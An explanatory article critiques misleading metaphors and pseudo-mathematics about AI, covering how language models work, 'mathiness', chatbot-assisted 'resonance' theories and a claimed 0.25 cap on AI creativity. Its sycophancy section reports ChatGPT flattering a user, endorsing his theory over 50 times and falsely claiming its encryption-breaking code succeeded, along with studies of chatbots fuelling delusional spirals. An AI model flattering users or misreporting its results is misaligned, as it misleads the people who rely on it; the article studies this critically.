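# Misleading metaphors and pseudo-mathematics in explanations of how AI thinks

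## What these framings are, and how a language model works

A framing of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any metaphor, analogy or formalism that people use to say what the system is or does. It can be a single word, such as "brain" or "autocomplete", or pages of equations with symbols for resonance, intelligence or creativity. Framings are hard to avoid because most people who have to make decisions about these systems, such as whether to trust an answer or how to regulate a product, will never look at the arithmetic inside. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes how such phrases often begin as remarks of limited scope and become "folk theories", informal explanations of the whole system, once people repeat them without the original argument. Lin finds that dismissive phrases, such as "just autocomplete", and admiring ones, such as "proto-mind",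 both describe one real feature as if it were the whole system. Judging either kind takes some knowledge of how the system works.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network that developers have trained to predict the next piece of text, called a token, and have usually trained further to act as an assistant. A token is a word or part of a word. In English most tokens are whole words, but *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), shows a 12-word German title split into 27 tokens. The network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The textbook gives sizes from under a billion parameters to many trillions.

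The calculation starts by replacing each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. A step called attention then mixes the vectors, so that the one standing for a word comes to depend on the words before it. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the result for the token at position t as

oₜ = Σⱼ softmax(qₜ · kⱼ / √d) vⱼ

Here q, k and v are three vectors that the network computes for each token. Multiplying qₜ and kⱼ entry by entry and adding the products gives a score for how well token j matches token t. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, keeps the scores from growing too large, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted sum of the v vectors. In one sentence shown in course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), the weights for the word "it" include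 a large one for "animal", the noun that "it" stands for. The network repeats this mixing over many layers, with other calculations in between, then converts the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model continues the words "So long and thanks for". It gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. (A real model would also give small probabilities to many thousands of other tokens.) To choose, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. It picks "all" if the number is below 0.44, "the" if it is between 0.44 and 0.77, "your" if between 0.77 and 0.92, and "that" if higher. If it picks "all", it adds the word to the text and runs the whole calculation again. This time "the" gets 0.77 and "your" 0.17, so the chance of the continuation "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The software repeats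 this, one token at a time, until the answer ends.

People can easily confuse the list of probabilities with the token the software draws from it. Developers can set the software to take the top token every time, or to give unlikely tokens a better chance, and neither setting changes the network. As Lin points out, a few bland answers sampled under one setting don't show that the model can only be bland.

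Training sets the parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts each next token in a large body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The error is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the text continued with "all", the error is −ln 0.44, about 0.82; if it continued with "that", the error is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. Lowering this error over trillions of tokens takes more than grammar. For example, Jurafsky and Martin point out that predicting what follows "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic. Developers then continue training on instructions paired with good responses, and on human judgments about which responses are better. Lin stresses that these later stages change the same parameters that encode the model's knowledge, so the assistant is not a mask over an unchanged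 model.

When a person types a prompt, Jurafsky and Martin explain, the model's parameters stay the same, and only the input and the intermediate results change. A user who spends a month discussing a chatbot's inner nature with it has therefore not altered the network, though the company may later train on the logs. Some products also store notes about a user and paste them into later prompts.

People rarely use the bare network. A product places its own instructions ahead of the user's text, looks up documents and adds them to the input, and treats some of the model's output as commands to run a program or query a database. It then adds the results to the input and repeats the process. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to public genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Other systems add a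 checker, a program that accepts or rejects a candidate answer by fixed rules. A proof checker, for instance, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. The model can then fail many times without harming the final result, because the system uses only answers that pass. AI systems now produce formally verified proofs of famous open problems, and Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, sees the effort needed to produce a correct proof falling toward zero. An argument about what next-token prediction can or cannot do may be sound for the network alone but fail to account for the system around it.

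### Metaphor, analogy, model and bare formalism

A metaphor describes one thing as another and leaves open which features they share. *The brain is a computer is a brain* (Baria and Cross, 2021) critiques one example, "the computer is a brain." People say that a laptop is sleeping or that a camera sees a face, and hardly notice the figure of speech. No measurement could refute the metaphor, but that is a problem only if people draw conclusions from it. Baria and Cross worry that they do, and quote an older warning that metaphors are most dangerous when people forget they are metaphors.

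An analogy makes the further claim that two systems share some relations, so what holds in one may hold in the other. The philosopher Mary Hesse worked out how to sort the relations that carry over from those that do not. Jurafsky and Martin explain pretraining through the Shannon game, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon. One player picks a passage and the other guesses it word by word, learning the right word after each guess. They call the game a metaphor, but it functions as an analogy because one can check it relation by relation. It is useful partly because its limits are easy to find. In both the game and pretraining, each guess depends only on the words so far, and the correction comes at once. But the human player already knows the language and names a single word, whereas the network starts with no information about the language and assigns a probability to every token.

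A mathematical model relates measurable quantities. For example, Jurafsky and Martin report a scaling law, found by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, in which the best number of parameters N and the best number of training tokens D both grow roughly as the square root of the amount of computation C. With a hundred times the computation, a developer should use about ten times the parameters and ten times the text. All three quantities can be counted, and the law would be wrong if the best number of parameters grew much faster than the best number of tokens as computation increased.

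Bare formalism looks like a scientific law but lacks the measurements behind one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom sets the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equal to optimization power divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making the system smarter. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, object that this equation assumes that terms such as "intelligence" and "optimization power" name quantities on a single scale. The equation also lacks a separate way to measure recalcitrance, so some value of it will fit any speed of progress we observe. Newton's law that acceleration equals force divided by mass has the same form, but physicists can measure force and mass separately. Bostrom's equation may still help a reader distinguish effort from difficulty, but a sentence would do that equally well.

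### What makes a claim testable

Unlike Bostrom's equation, the scaling law has operational definitions, which are stated procedures for measuring what a word or symbol refers to. An operational definition can be too narrow, as when a test score stands in for the whole of "reading", but it at least lets two people who disagree find out whether they disagree about the same thing.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed this in the 1930s as the mark of a scientific theory. He liked to contrast Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted how far starlight would bend near the Sun and could have failed when astronomers measured it, with the psychoanalytic theories of the day, which seemed able to explain any behavior. The criterion has limits. Pure mathematics rules out no observation, which is not a flaw, and a scientist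 can often blame a failed prediction on the instruments instead of the theory. The criterion works best as a way to ask a theory's defenders what result would make them give it up.

Even a theory that survives its tests may add nothing, so it should be compared with a baseline, the plainer explanation or method that it has to predict better than. Lipton and Steinhardt give an example from language modeling. Researchers had published a series of improvements and credited them to complex new network designs. When Melis and colleagues tuned the old and new designs equally carefully, a standard design, hardly modified since 1997, performed best. The earlier gains had come from tuning, not from the new designs.

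### Wishful mnemonics

Such complaints are nearly as old as the field. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, which attacked "wishful mnemonics", memorable names in a program's code that assume an ability the program has not yet been shown to have. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a passage in which McDermott says that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". McDermott says the researcher should instead call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding.

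McDermott applied the same treatment to programs that stored facts as labeled links, such as "happiness is a state of mind". If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program contains only the much less impressive information that happiness is a G1073. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, renames every term, leaving G1071(G1072, G1073). The English labels had supplied all the meaning, so nobody could tell from what remained whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers.

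Lipton and Steinhardt cite the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who listed "attention" among the "suitcase words" that pack many meanings together. If we rename the attention step G0034, the formula above still specifies exactly what the step computes. The new name removes only the suggestion that the network concentrates on something as a person does, which would need separate evidence. "Attention" is therefore a harmless label for the formula, but it is wishful to treat it as a plain description of psychology without that evidence.

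Mitchell makes the same criticism of the terms "neural" network and machine "learning", and of the names of tests. When programs outscored people on benchmarks with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", news outlets announced that computers now read better than humans, although the tests covered narrow tasks and many of them let programs succeed through statistical shortcuts. Some of Mitchell's remarks about what machines could not do are now out of date, because language models have taken on a far wider range of tasks, but the argument about names does not depend on those remarks. McDermott's objection applied only "until proven innocent", so a name stops being wishful once someone has shown that the program has the ability it names.

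Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, draw a stricter lesson from the same passage. They want writers to avoid "reasoning" and "recognize", and even "asked" a chatbot, and to describe instead what people use the software to do. Their concern about misplaced trust is reasonable, but their advice goes beyond McDermott's. Renaming the loop G0034 leaves open whether it understands anything, while banning the word means assuming that it doesn't.

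### Mathiness

Mathematical symbols can make a theory seem better supported than it is, just as the name "UNDERSTAND" can make a program seem more capable than it is. The economist Paul Romer calls this "mathiness". *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (Romer, 2015) describes a style that mixes words and symbols but leaves room for slippage between them, and between theory and observation. The mathematics lends authority to a claim without supporting it. Romer points out that "capital" in Robert Solow's 1956 theory of growth corresponded to a variable in the equations, to figures in the national accounts and to machines that anyone could go and see. By contrast, Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott introduced an input called "location" in 2010 that had no unit and referred to nothing a person could observe. They still asserted that a country's supply of it is proportional to its number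 of residents. Romer asks whether a 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as a 5-year-old.

It is easy to accuse someone of mathiness. Romer's paper drew on work by Krusell and Smith to criticize the theory in a paper by Piketty and Zucman, and Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* replied that Krusell and Smith were the ones guilty of mathiness. The accusation is useful only if the critic identifies the term that has no measure or the step that does not follow.

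Lipton and Steinhardt brought the word "mathiness" into machine learning, and they identify the specific steps they object to. The paper that introduced Adam, a widely used procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, included a theorem that the procedure settles on the best answer for convex problems, roughly those where every downhill path leads to the same bottom. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, but Adam still worked well in practice, which suggests that its success depended little on the theorem. Steinhardt gives a theorem from one of his own earlier papers as another example, and Lipton recalls being told as a student that a paper needed more equations because reviewers find them convincing. They say they chose their examples to start a discussion, so their essay shows that respected researchers use mathematics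 this way, but not how often.

### Four questions for any framing

These warnings suggest what to ask of any account of an AI system, whether it is a slogan or a page of equations. What exactly is the claim, and what does the framing hide? What do the claim's terms refer to, and how would someone measure them? What was tested, and against what baseline?

Lipton and Steinhardt's discussion of batch normalization shows that a technique can work even when the explanation for it is doubtful. Batch normalization rescales the numbers that pass between a network's layers during training. Its inventors claimed that it helps by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of those numbers during training. The difference between two distributions can be measured in many ways, and they never specified which one they meant. Experiments supported the technique, but some later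 work suggests that the explanation may be wrong. The technical phrase made it harder to see that the explanation was a guess, and another paper soon repeated the explanation as "well-known".

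## Theories of AI minds written with chatbots: recursion, resonance and fields

Since early 2025, online forums about AI have received a stream of amateur theories that explain AI, or consciousness itself, by "recursion", "resonance", "coherence" or a "semantic field". The authors often developed these theories in long conversations with a chatbot, which supplied much of the wording and many of the equations. On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, a contributor who goes by eggsyntax wrote a guide for people in this position, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025). ("LLM" stands for large language model.)

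eggsyntax lists the usual signs. The supposed breakthrough is in physics, mathematics, AI, computer science, cryptography or consciousness, and often combines several of them. The person has not published peer-reviewed research in the area. The text mixes newly coined terms with words such as "fractal", "quantum" and "emergent". The chatbot has confirmed the breakthrough, either well into a conversation or with its memory feature turned on, and may have praised the person as well as the idea. Sometimes it has even presented the person's doubts as a sign that the theory is right, which leaves nothing that could count against it.

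Recursion, resonance and coherence, favorite words in these theories, all have exact uses. A recursive procedure calls itself. A wine glass resonates when a sound drives it at the frequency it rings at when tapped. Two waves are coherent if their peaks keep a fixed relation to each other. A theorist who applies these words to a language model has to say what calls itself, what vibrates and at what frequency, or which waves are coherent.

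### Adding quantities with different units

Anyone can check an equation's units without knowing the field. eggsyntax reports that posts of this kind often add quantities with completely different units, and gives a mock example that adds the number of seconds since the Big Bang to "the current level of meaningness".

Suppose a theory scores conversations by adding their meaning, on a scale from 0 to 10, to their length. Conversation A has a meaning of 8 and lasts one hour, and conversation B has a meaning of 5 and lasts five hours. If we measure length in hours, B scores higher, by 10 to 9. If we measure it in days, A scores higher, by about 8.04 to 5.21. The method fails because the ranking of the same two conversations depends on the choice of unit.

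A formula can add quantities with different units if a conversion factor puts them in the same unit. Speed, for example, converts time to distance, because meters per second multiplied by seconds leaves meters. A theorist could write "meaning + c × time", but would have to say what c is and how to measure it.

### The brain as a resonance chamber

We can apply the same test to every symbol in three public posts by private individuals. The test doesn't depend on how much of each post, if any, came from a chatbot.

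A draft on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes that the brain works as a resonator, and that meaning is a pattern of activity across the whole brain. Its central equation is

dψ/dt = −i(L₀ + δL)ψ − γψ + S(t)

Here ψ is a list of complex numbers that describes the brain's activity, and dψ/dt is the rate at which the list changes. L₀ is a matrix built from a map of the brain's connections, δL adjusts it for working memory and recent associations, γ sets how fast activity dies away, and S(t) is input from the senses. Researchers could take L₀ from a real wiring map, but the draft has no procedure for measuring ψ. Each complex number has a size and an angle, and the author doesn't say which recording would supply them for each part of the brain. The equation also needs a constant to turn L₀ into a rate per second, because a matrix that counts connections has no unit of time. That constant would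 set the frequency of every oscillation in the theory.

The author says that the complex numbers are a convenience borrowed from quantum graph theory and makes no claim about quantum effects in the brain. The author also describes the matrix's eigenmodes, the patterns that the matrix only rescales, as the shapes that activity naturally tends toward. The i prevents this when there is no input, δL is fixed and the connections are ordinary two-way ones, because a mode with eigenvalue λ then changes over time as e^(−iλt) × e^(−γt). The first factor makes the mode oscillate, and the second makes it fade at the same rate γ as every other mode. No mode outlasts the others, so activity doesn't tend toward any of them. A mode can dominate if the input drives it close to its own frequency, which is true resonance, but the draft doesn't describe the input's rhythm.

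The author also describes the self as a set of attractors, meaning states to which activity returns from a range of starting points. But with δL fixed and the input steady, this equation has exactly one such state. It could have several only if δL changed along with ψ, and the author gives no rule for how it would change.

The draft also distinguishes learning, which changes the strength of existing connections, from understanding, which adds new ones. The author expects learning to shift the modes smoothly and understanding to shift them abruptly, and asks readers whether this holds up formally. It doesn't, because in the draft's equation, adding a connection of strength w changes the matrix exactly as strengthening an existing one by w does, and neither change moves any eigenvalue by more than 2w. The brain may well treat the two differently.

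Finally, the author proposes that the felt intensity of an experience is proportional to |dψ/dt|, the speed at which the whole field changes. An oscillation changes faster if its frequency is higher, so a rhythm of 40 cycles per second would feel about four times as intense as an equally large rhythm of 10. This claim is definite, but it may be contradicted by some epileptic seizures, which produce very large swings in the brain's electrical activity while the patient is unaware of anything.

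To the author's credit, the draft lists four results that would count against it:

- Researchers show that the brain processes meaning in specific places, and that connections across the whole brain play no significant causal role.
- In a sparse network, changing connection strengths alone produces as much generalization to new cases as adding connections.
- People's ratings of intensity do not track the rate of change in EEG, a recording of electrical activity from the scalp.
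- Language models are no more self-consistent when their prompt includes a description of their own character.

None of these tests checks the mathematics, though a laboratory could run the EEG one with ordinary equipment. A researcher can calculate the EEG's rate of change without L₀, γ or i, and the calculation is the same whatever equation the brain obeys. A language model may keep to a description in its prompt simply because attention draws on earlier tokens. To test the equation, someone would have to compute the modes from a measured wiring map, set the constants using half of the recordings, and predict the other half better than a simple baseline, such as assuming that activity stays about the same from one moment to the next.

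### Pain as a risk term

A post on LessWrong describes a system that its creator calls a symbolic intelligence and presents as a form of artificial general intelligence. Most of the system's symbols refer to things a program can compute, but their names are misleading.

The main formula, Q(t) = cos(ψₛ, ψ̂ₜ), defines what the author calls the "Quality of Truth". The cosine compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. One list represents the system's intended message and the other its output. The system turns text into these lists by hashing, a fixed but arbitrary rule that assigns each token one of 256 positions, so texts that share more tokens score higher. In the simplest version of hashing, "the Moon is made of cheese" and "the Moon is made of rock" share five of their six words and score about 0.83. If "the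 Moon is made of cheese" is both the intended message and the output, the score is a perfect 1, because the formula measures only whether the two are consistent and doesn't test whether either is true.

The author also makes the system change its behavior when Q crosses values such as 0.07 and 0.05. The cosine between two random directions in 256 dimensions is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06, above or below zero, so chance alone can produce values as large as these thresholds.

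According to the post, the minimum ingredients of consciousness are choice, pain and memory. In the program, choice is a random draw from a probability distribution. Memory is a running average, such as nine tenths of the old value plus one tenth of the new. Pain is a risk term, such as "conditional value at risk", a measure that banks use to limit their worst losses. It might average the five largest of a hundred errors, and training would then adjust the system to reduce that average. If we apply McDermott's old test for wishful names and rename the term G0034, the program runs exactly as before, but we no longer have any reason to think it feels pain.

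The author offers the system's statements about itself, along with some of its jokes, as evidence of self-awareness. But the system steers an existing language model without changing its parameters, and language models readily produce such statements and jokes on their own. A fair test would compare the same model with and without the added parts, and the author reports no such comparison.

### Model weights as a hologram

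A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, claims that a language model's weights form a "resonance-holographic field", and that this is a model with testable predictions, not just a metaphor. A hologram is a recording of the interference between two beams of light. If R and O describe the beams at some point on the film, the film records |R + O|² there, and the part of that result that depends on both beams lets a viewer see the scene again. Each piece of the film carries some information about the whole scene, and a neural network similarly spreads what it has learned over many weights. But a weight is an ordinary number, with no angle to represent a wave's phase, and the commenter doesn't say which two waves are interfering.

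The author predicts that developers will be unable to filter bias out of a model, that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) will have unpredictable side effects, and that models trained on one another's output will drift away from reality. All three predictions follow, at least in a weaker form, from the ordinary account of training, with no need for waves. The training examples all adjust the same set of parameters, so a bias found throughout the data affects many parameters, and later training for one purpose can disrupt the model's performance on another. The drift comes from sampling. Suppose a phrase has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a model writes 1,000 phrases for its successor to learn from. The chance that this phrase never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a successor that never sees it is unlikely to produce it. Over several generations, rare facts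 and expressions disappear.

The two accounts differ in their predictions only where the hologram claim is stronger. On the ordinary account, filtering the training data should remove some of a bias, whereas on the hologram view the imprint should remain. Someone could test this by training one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then measuring the bias in each. If the filtered model were less biased, the hologram view would not account for the result without a new explanation.

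### How a chatbot builds a theory and then confirms it

A chatbot can write the equations for such a theory and then endorse them, because chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with their users and flattering them. Training on human ratings encourages this, because people like praise. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, an earlier LessWrong post, adds that language models are extremely good at working out from small clues what a user would like to read. Leading questions about a new theory of mind provide many such clues.

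In *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* (2025), Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times used a transcript of more than 3,000 pages to trace one case. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. When the conversation moved on to physics, Brooks said current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Over three weeks and 300 hours, the conversation produced a framework called Chronoarithmics, in which numbers "emerge" over time. Brooks wrote 90,000 words, and ChatGPT generated more than a million.

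Brooks asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. When he wanted proof, it wrote programs to break encryption. They made little progress, but it reported success anyway. When the experts he wrote to did not answer, it told him this was because his findings were so serious. The reporters showed the work to the mathematician Terence Tao, who said it blurred the precise meanings of mathematical terms with their informal meanings. Romer made much the same complaint about mathiness in economics.

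Brooks finally described the theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero. Yet when Hill and Freedman gave excerpts from the ChatGPT conversation to a version of Gemini and to Anthropic's Claude, both continued it much as ChatGPT had. The difference was that Brooks had told Gemini the whole story in his first message instead of building it up piece by piece. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, compared chatbots to improvising actors, who add to the scene under way. She also pointed out that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats means a new chat may not be a fresh start.

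One case can't show how typical these exchanges are. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages from 19 users who had reported psychological harm. Nine of the logs included new pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of its messages, and conversations tended to last longer after such messages. This percentage is approximate because a language model labeled the messages, and it agreed with the researchers' majority judgment on about 78% of a test sample. The study had no comparison group of unharmed users, so it can't show that flattery caused the delusions.

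Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect of memory more directly. They collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 students, then asked models for advice about personal conflicts with and without this background. A stored profile of the user raised agreeableness by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in GPT 5.1, so developers may be able to avoid the problem. Models might respond differently to a theory of consciousness than to a request for personal advice.

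Reasoning better may not be enough to protect a user. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfectly logical user considering a yes-or-no question. The user begins at 50% and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Each item of evidence has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the right answer, so a report that favors the wrong answer multiplies the odds of that answer by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5. After twelve more reports for the wrong answer than against it, the odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and the user is over 99% confident in the wrong answer.

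An impartial chatbot will rarely produce such a run, because most of the evidence supports the truth. A sycophantic one picks or invents evidence for whichever answer the user has just expressed, so a small early leaning grows. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, significantly more users became 99% sure of the wrong answer than with an impartial chatbot. When all the replies were sycophantic, half the users did. Restricting the chatbot to true statements only partly helped, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Warning the user also only partly helped. However, the simulated user learns about the question only from the chatbot, whereas Brooks escaped by asking elsewhere.

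Chatbots can also make a weak theory look like research. *PseudoBench* (2026) tested seven AI agents that plan experiments, run code and write papers, asking them for reports supporting 200 pseudoscientific claims. The agents almost never refused, and on average took between 3.5 and 14 minutes per report. The best "resistance" score was 27.4%, but this number is hard to interpret because an agent loses points for writing a well-organized paper as well as for defending a false claim. Reports on mathematics and mysticism scored about 74 out of 100 for how faithfully they preserved the original claim, while those on physics, engineering and earth science scored about 86. The researchers suggest that mathematics scored lower because an agent can check a mathematical claim by calculation, and mysticism because its claims don't sound like science. Theories of resonance or fields can easily be written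 with equations, which makes them sound scientific, and they are hard to refute quickly.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. But users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs-up ratings than average, so developers who train on such ratings may be rewarding the problem. *On ChatGPT psychosis and LLM sycophancy*, another LessWrong post, argues that the alarm resembles a moral panic, since some of ChatGPT's 122 million daily users would have had a crisis anyway. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the researcher Stevie Chancellor says that AI can start the downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make a person prone to delusions.

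### Checking a theory, and who gets to publish one

eggsyntax's three-step check makes deliberate use of the fresh start that helped Brooks. In the first step, the person gives a written account of the theory to a different, up-to-date model with all memory turned off, and asks for a critical analysis without saying whose work it is. The person should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and should not take the criticism back to the original chatbot, which will probably explain it away. The second step is to state a specific hypothesis, register in advance what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong, preferably one where existing theories predict something else. (Another LessWrong member objected that good science often has no hypothesis.) Only then should the person write the shortest possible version and ask other people for comments.

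The first step is the least reliable. A reader tried it on a deliberately crankish essay arguing that aging extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised the essay lavishly, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were more critical. Another reader generated a very long text with chatbots and never read the final version, yet GPT-5 Pro ranked it above several well-known essays. Asking for "brutal honesty" doesn't solve this. As *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* points out, a critic that attacks everything is as useless as one that praises everything, because neither can tell a good idea from a bad one. An experiment can make that distinction, so eggsyntax considers the second step more important.

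Forum moderators don't have time to do any of this for every submission, so they set rules about the writing instead. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, from March 2025, barred first-time writers from including any AI-generated text. It asked established members to spend at least one minute on every 50 words and to vouch for everything in the post. The site's 2026 policy, *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy*, requires authors to put AI-written passages in labeled blocks. Software rejects posts that score too high on an AI-text detector, even those by established members. The moderators reason that readers should be able to ask an author why they believe a sentence, and an author who did not write it may have no answer. Rejected authors often receive a notice that they may be in a "sycophancy trap", which advises them to talk to people and work on smaller, more specific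 questions. The Effective Altruism Forum has been less strict, and in July 2026 decided to try labeling posts automatically by their detector score.

When eggsyntax's guide appeared, some people mocked the whole idea of using language models in science. eggsyntax replied that scientists use the models for a great deal of real work, and that an idea's validity depends on its content, whatever produced it. The case for that reply has become stronger since, as AI systems have produced major mathematical results that proof checkers confirmed. A rule against AI-written text will therefore sometimes exclude a correct idea. This mainly hurts outsiders, who have no colleagues to vouch for them and may need help with English or academic style. In *A letter to the editor*, a newcomer to LessWrong describes reading the rejected posts to learn the rules and being surprised at how many had been rejected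 as AI-written.

Moderators reply that they can't easily pick out the valuable exceptions, because a chatbot writes up good and bad ideas in the same confident style. Authors can misjudge their own drafts too. When LessWrong announced its 2026 rules, one member objected that they would spoil a long series of posts. The member was dictating the posts and having Claude tidy them up, and could see no loss of quality. The member later reported that the tidied drafts were "basically useless" to other readers and that almost every sentence had needed rewriting by hand.

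## The claim that AI creativity is capped at 0.25

Formulas with unmeasured terms also appear in peer-reviewed journals. In November 2025 David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, published *The Cat Sat on the xxx?* in the Journal of Creative Behavior, arguing that mathematics limits how creative a language model can be. Cropley puts the limit at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the abstract places it at the boundary between amateur and professional human creativity.

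### The derivation

Psychologists commonly define a creative product as one that is both original and effective, meaning that it does its job. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains that Cropley turned this definition into a multiplication:

C = E × N

Here C is creativity, E is effectiveness and N is novelty, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A product with no effectiveness or no novelty gets a creativity score of 0, and one that scores 0.9 on both gets 0.81.

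Cropley then argues that a language model has to trade one quality for the other. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is very probable, so it fits well but surprises nobody. "Red wrench" would be surprising but makes little sense. Cropley represents this trade-off as a straight line, N = 1 − E, which gives

C = E × (1 − E) = E − E²

We can rewrite this as 0.25 − (E − 0.5)². A square is never negative, so C can't exceed 0.25, and it reaches 0.25 only when E and N are both 0.5. The algebra is correct, but as with the theorems that AI "cannot" do something, the conclusion depends on what the symbols stand for.

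### What E and N would have to measure

The only number inside the model that could serve as E is the probability it gives each token. But all the good continuations have to share the available probability, so a word can be effective and still have a low probability. If twenty words fit a sentence equally well, each might have a probability of about 0.05.

In the textbook example from the first section, a model continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44 and "that" at 0.08. Both continuations are good English. If probability is effectiveness, "all" scores 0.44 × 0.56, or about 0.25, and "that" scores 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.07. The formula gives almost the highest possible creativity score to the word that continues the title of Douglas Adams's novel *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish*.

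The straight line is a separate problem. Novelty and effectiveness may well tend to pull against each other, but N = 1 − E is a much stronger claim than that. Suppose judges give five ideas these scores:

| Idea | E | N | E × N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The correlation between E and N is clearly negative, at about −0.59, but the fifth idea is far above the supposed limit. Even a strict trade-off could follow a curve. If N were 1 − E², the maximum would be about 0.38. Dolan mentions that the straight line simplifies ideas from information theory, where the usual measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability. Multiplying that by the probability gives a maximum of 0.37 with natural logarithms and 0.53 with logarithms to base 2, so the limit would depend on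 the choice of unit.

People also judge whole poems and proofs rather than single tokens. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, a text of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a probability of 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. By the formula, this text is almost perfectly novel and almost perfectly useless, with a creativity near zero. If we average the scores of the tokens instead, it gets 0.25, the highest possible score. Neither result depends on whether the text is a fine sonnet or nonsense.

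The same algebra would cap a human writer's score at 0.25. A language model can assign a probability to any text, and "mat" gets the same score whoever wrote it. According to Dolan, human creators can escape the limit by combining extreme novelty with extreme effectiveness. That is possible only if someone judges the effectiveness of human work in another way, such as by asking readers. But then E measures different things for people and models, so their scores can't be compared.

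The definition of novelty also determines whether any evidence could count against the cap. If novelty is defined as 1 − E, nothing a model writes can score above 0.25, however good it is. If judges instead score novelty and effectiveness separately, the cap is a prediction that has to be tested.

### Amateur, professional or average

Cropley used the "Four C" model of creativity to interpret 0.25 in human terms. Its levels are mini-c (personal insights), little-c (everyday amateur work), Pro-c (professional expertise) and Big-C (legendary achievement). The model doesn't assign numbers to these levels, so placing 0.25 among them requires a further assumption. If the four levels divided the scale evenly, 0.25 would separate mini-c from little-c. If professional work began at the midpoint of both effectiveness and novelty, the boundary would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, as Cropley's interpretation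 requires. Researchers would have to score amateur and professional works on this scale to justify either choice.

Dolan reports that Cropley also cites studies in which AI-written stories and solutions ranked between the 40th and 50th percentiles of human work. These rankings are evidence about how good those models were, but they don't connect any percentile to a score of 0.25.

The University of South Australia (2025) announced that the study had "smashed the myth" that AI could soon replace the most creative writers and artists. In the announcement, Cropley says that a model's creativity is "capped at the level of an average human" and that it "will always produce something average". The abstract sets a higher limit than this, close to the level of a professional, which the average person is not near. A maximum also can't show that a model's work is always average, because the work can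 fall below it.

The announcement includes the qualification "under current design principles", but it omits the simplifications that Dolan lists. Besides the straight line, the analysis assumes that the software either always takes the most probable token or samples in a simple way. It doesn't cover every way of prompting a model, and it leaves out editing by people. NDTV's headline, *Generative AI Produces Only Average-Level Creative Work*, presented a theoretical maximum as a finding about actual work, although the calculation didn't measure any.

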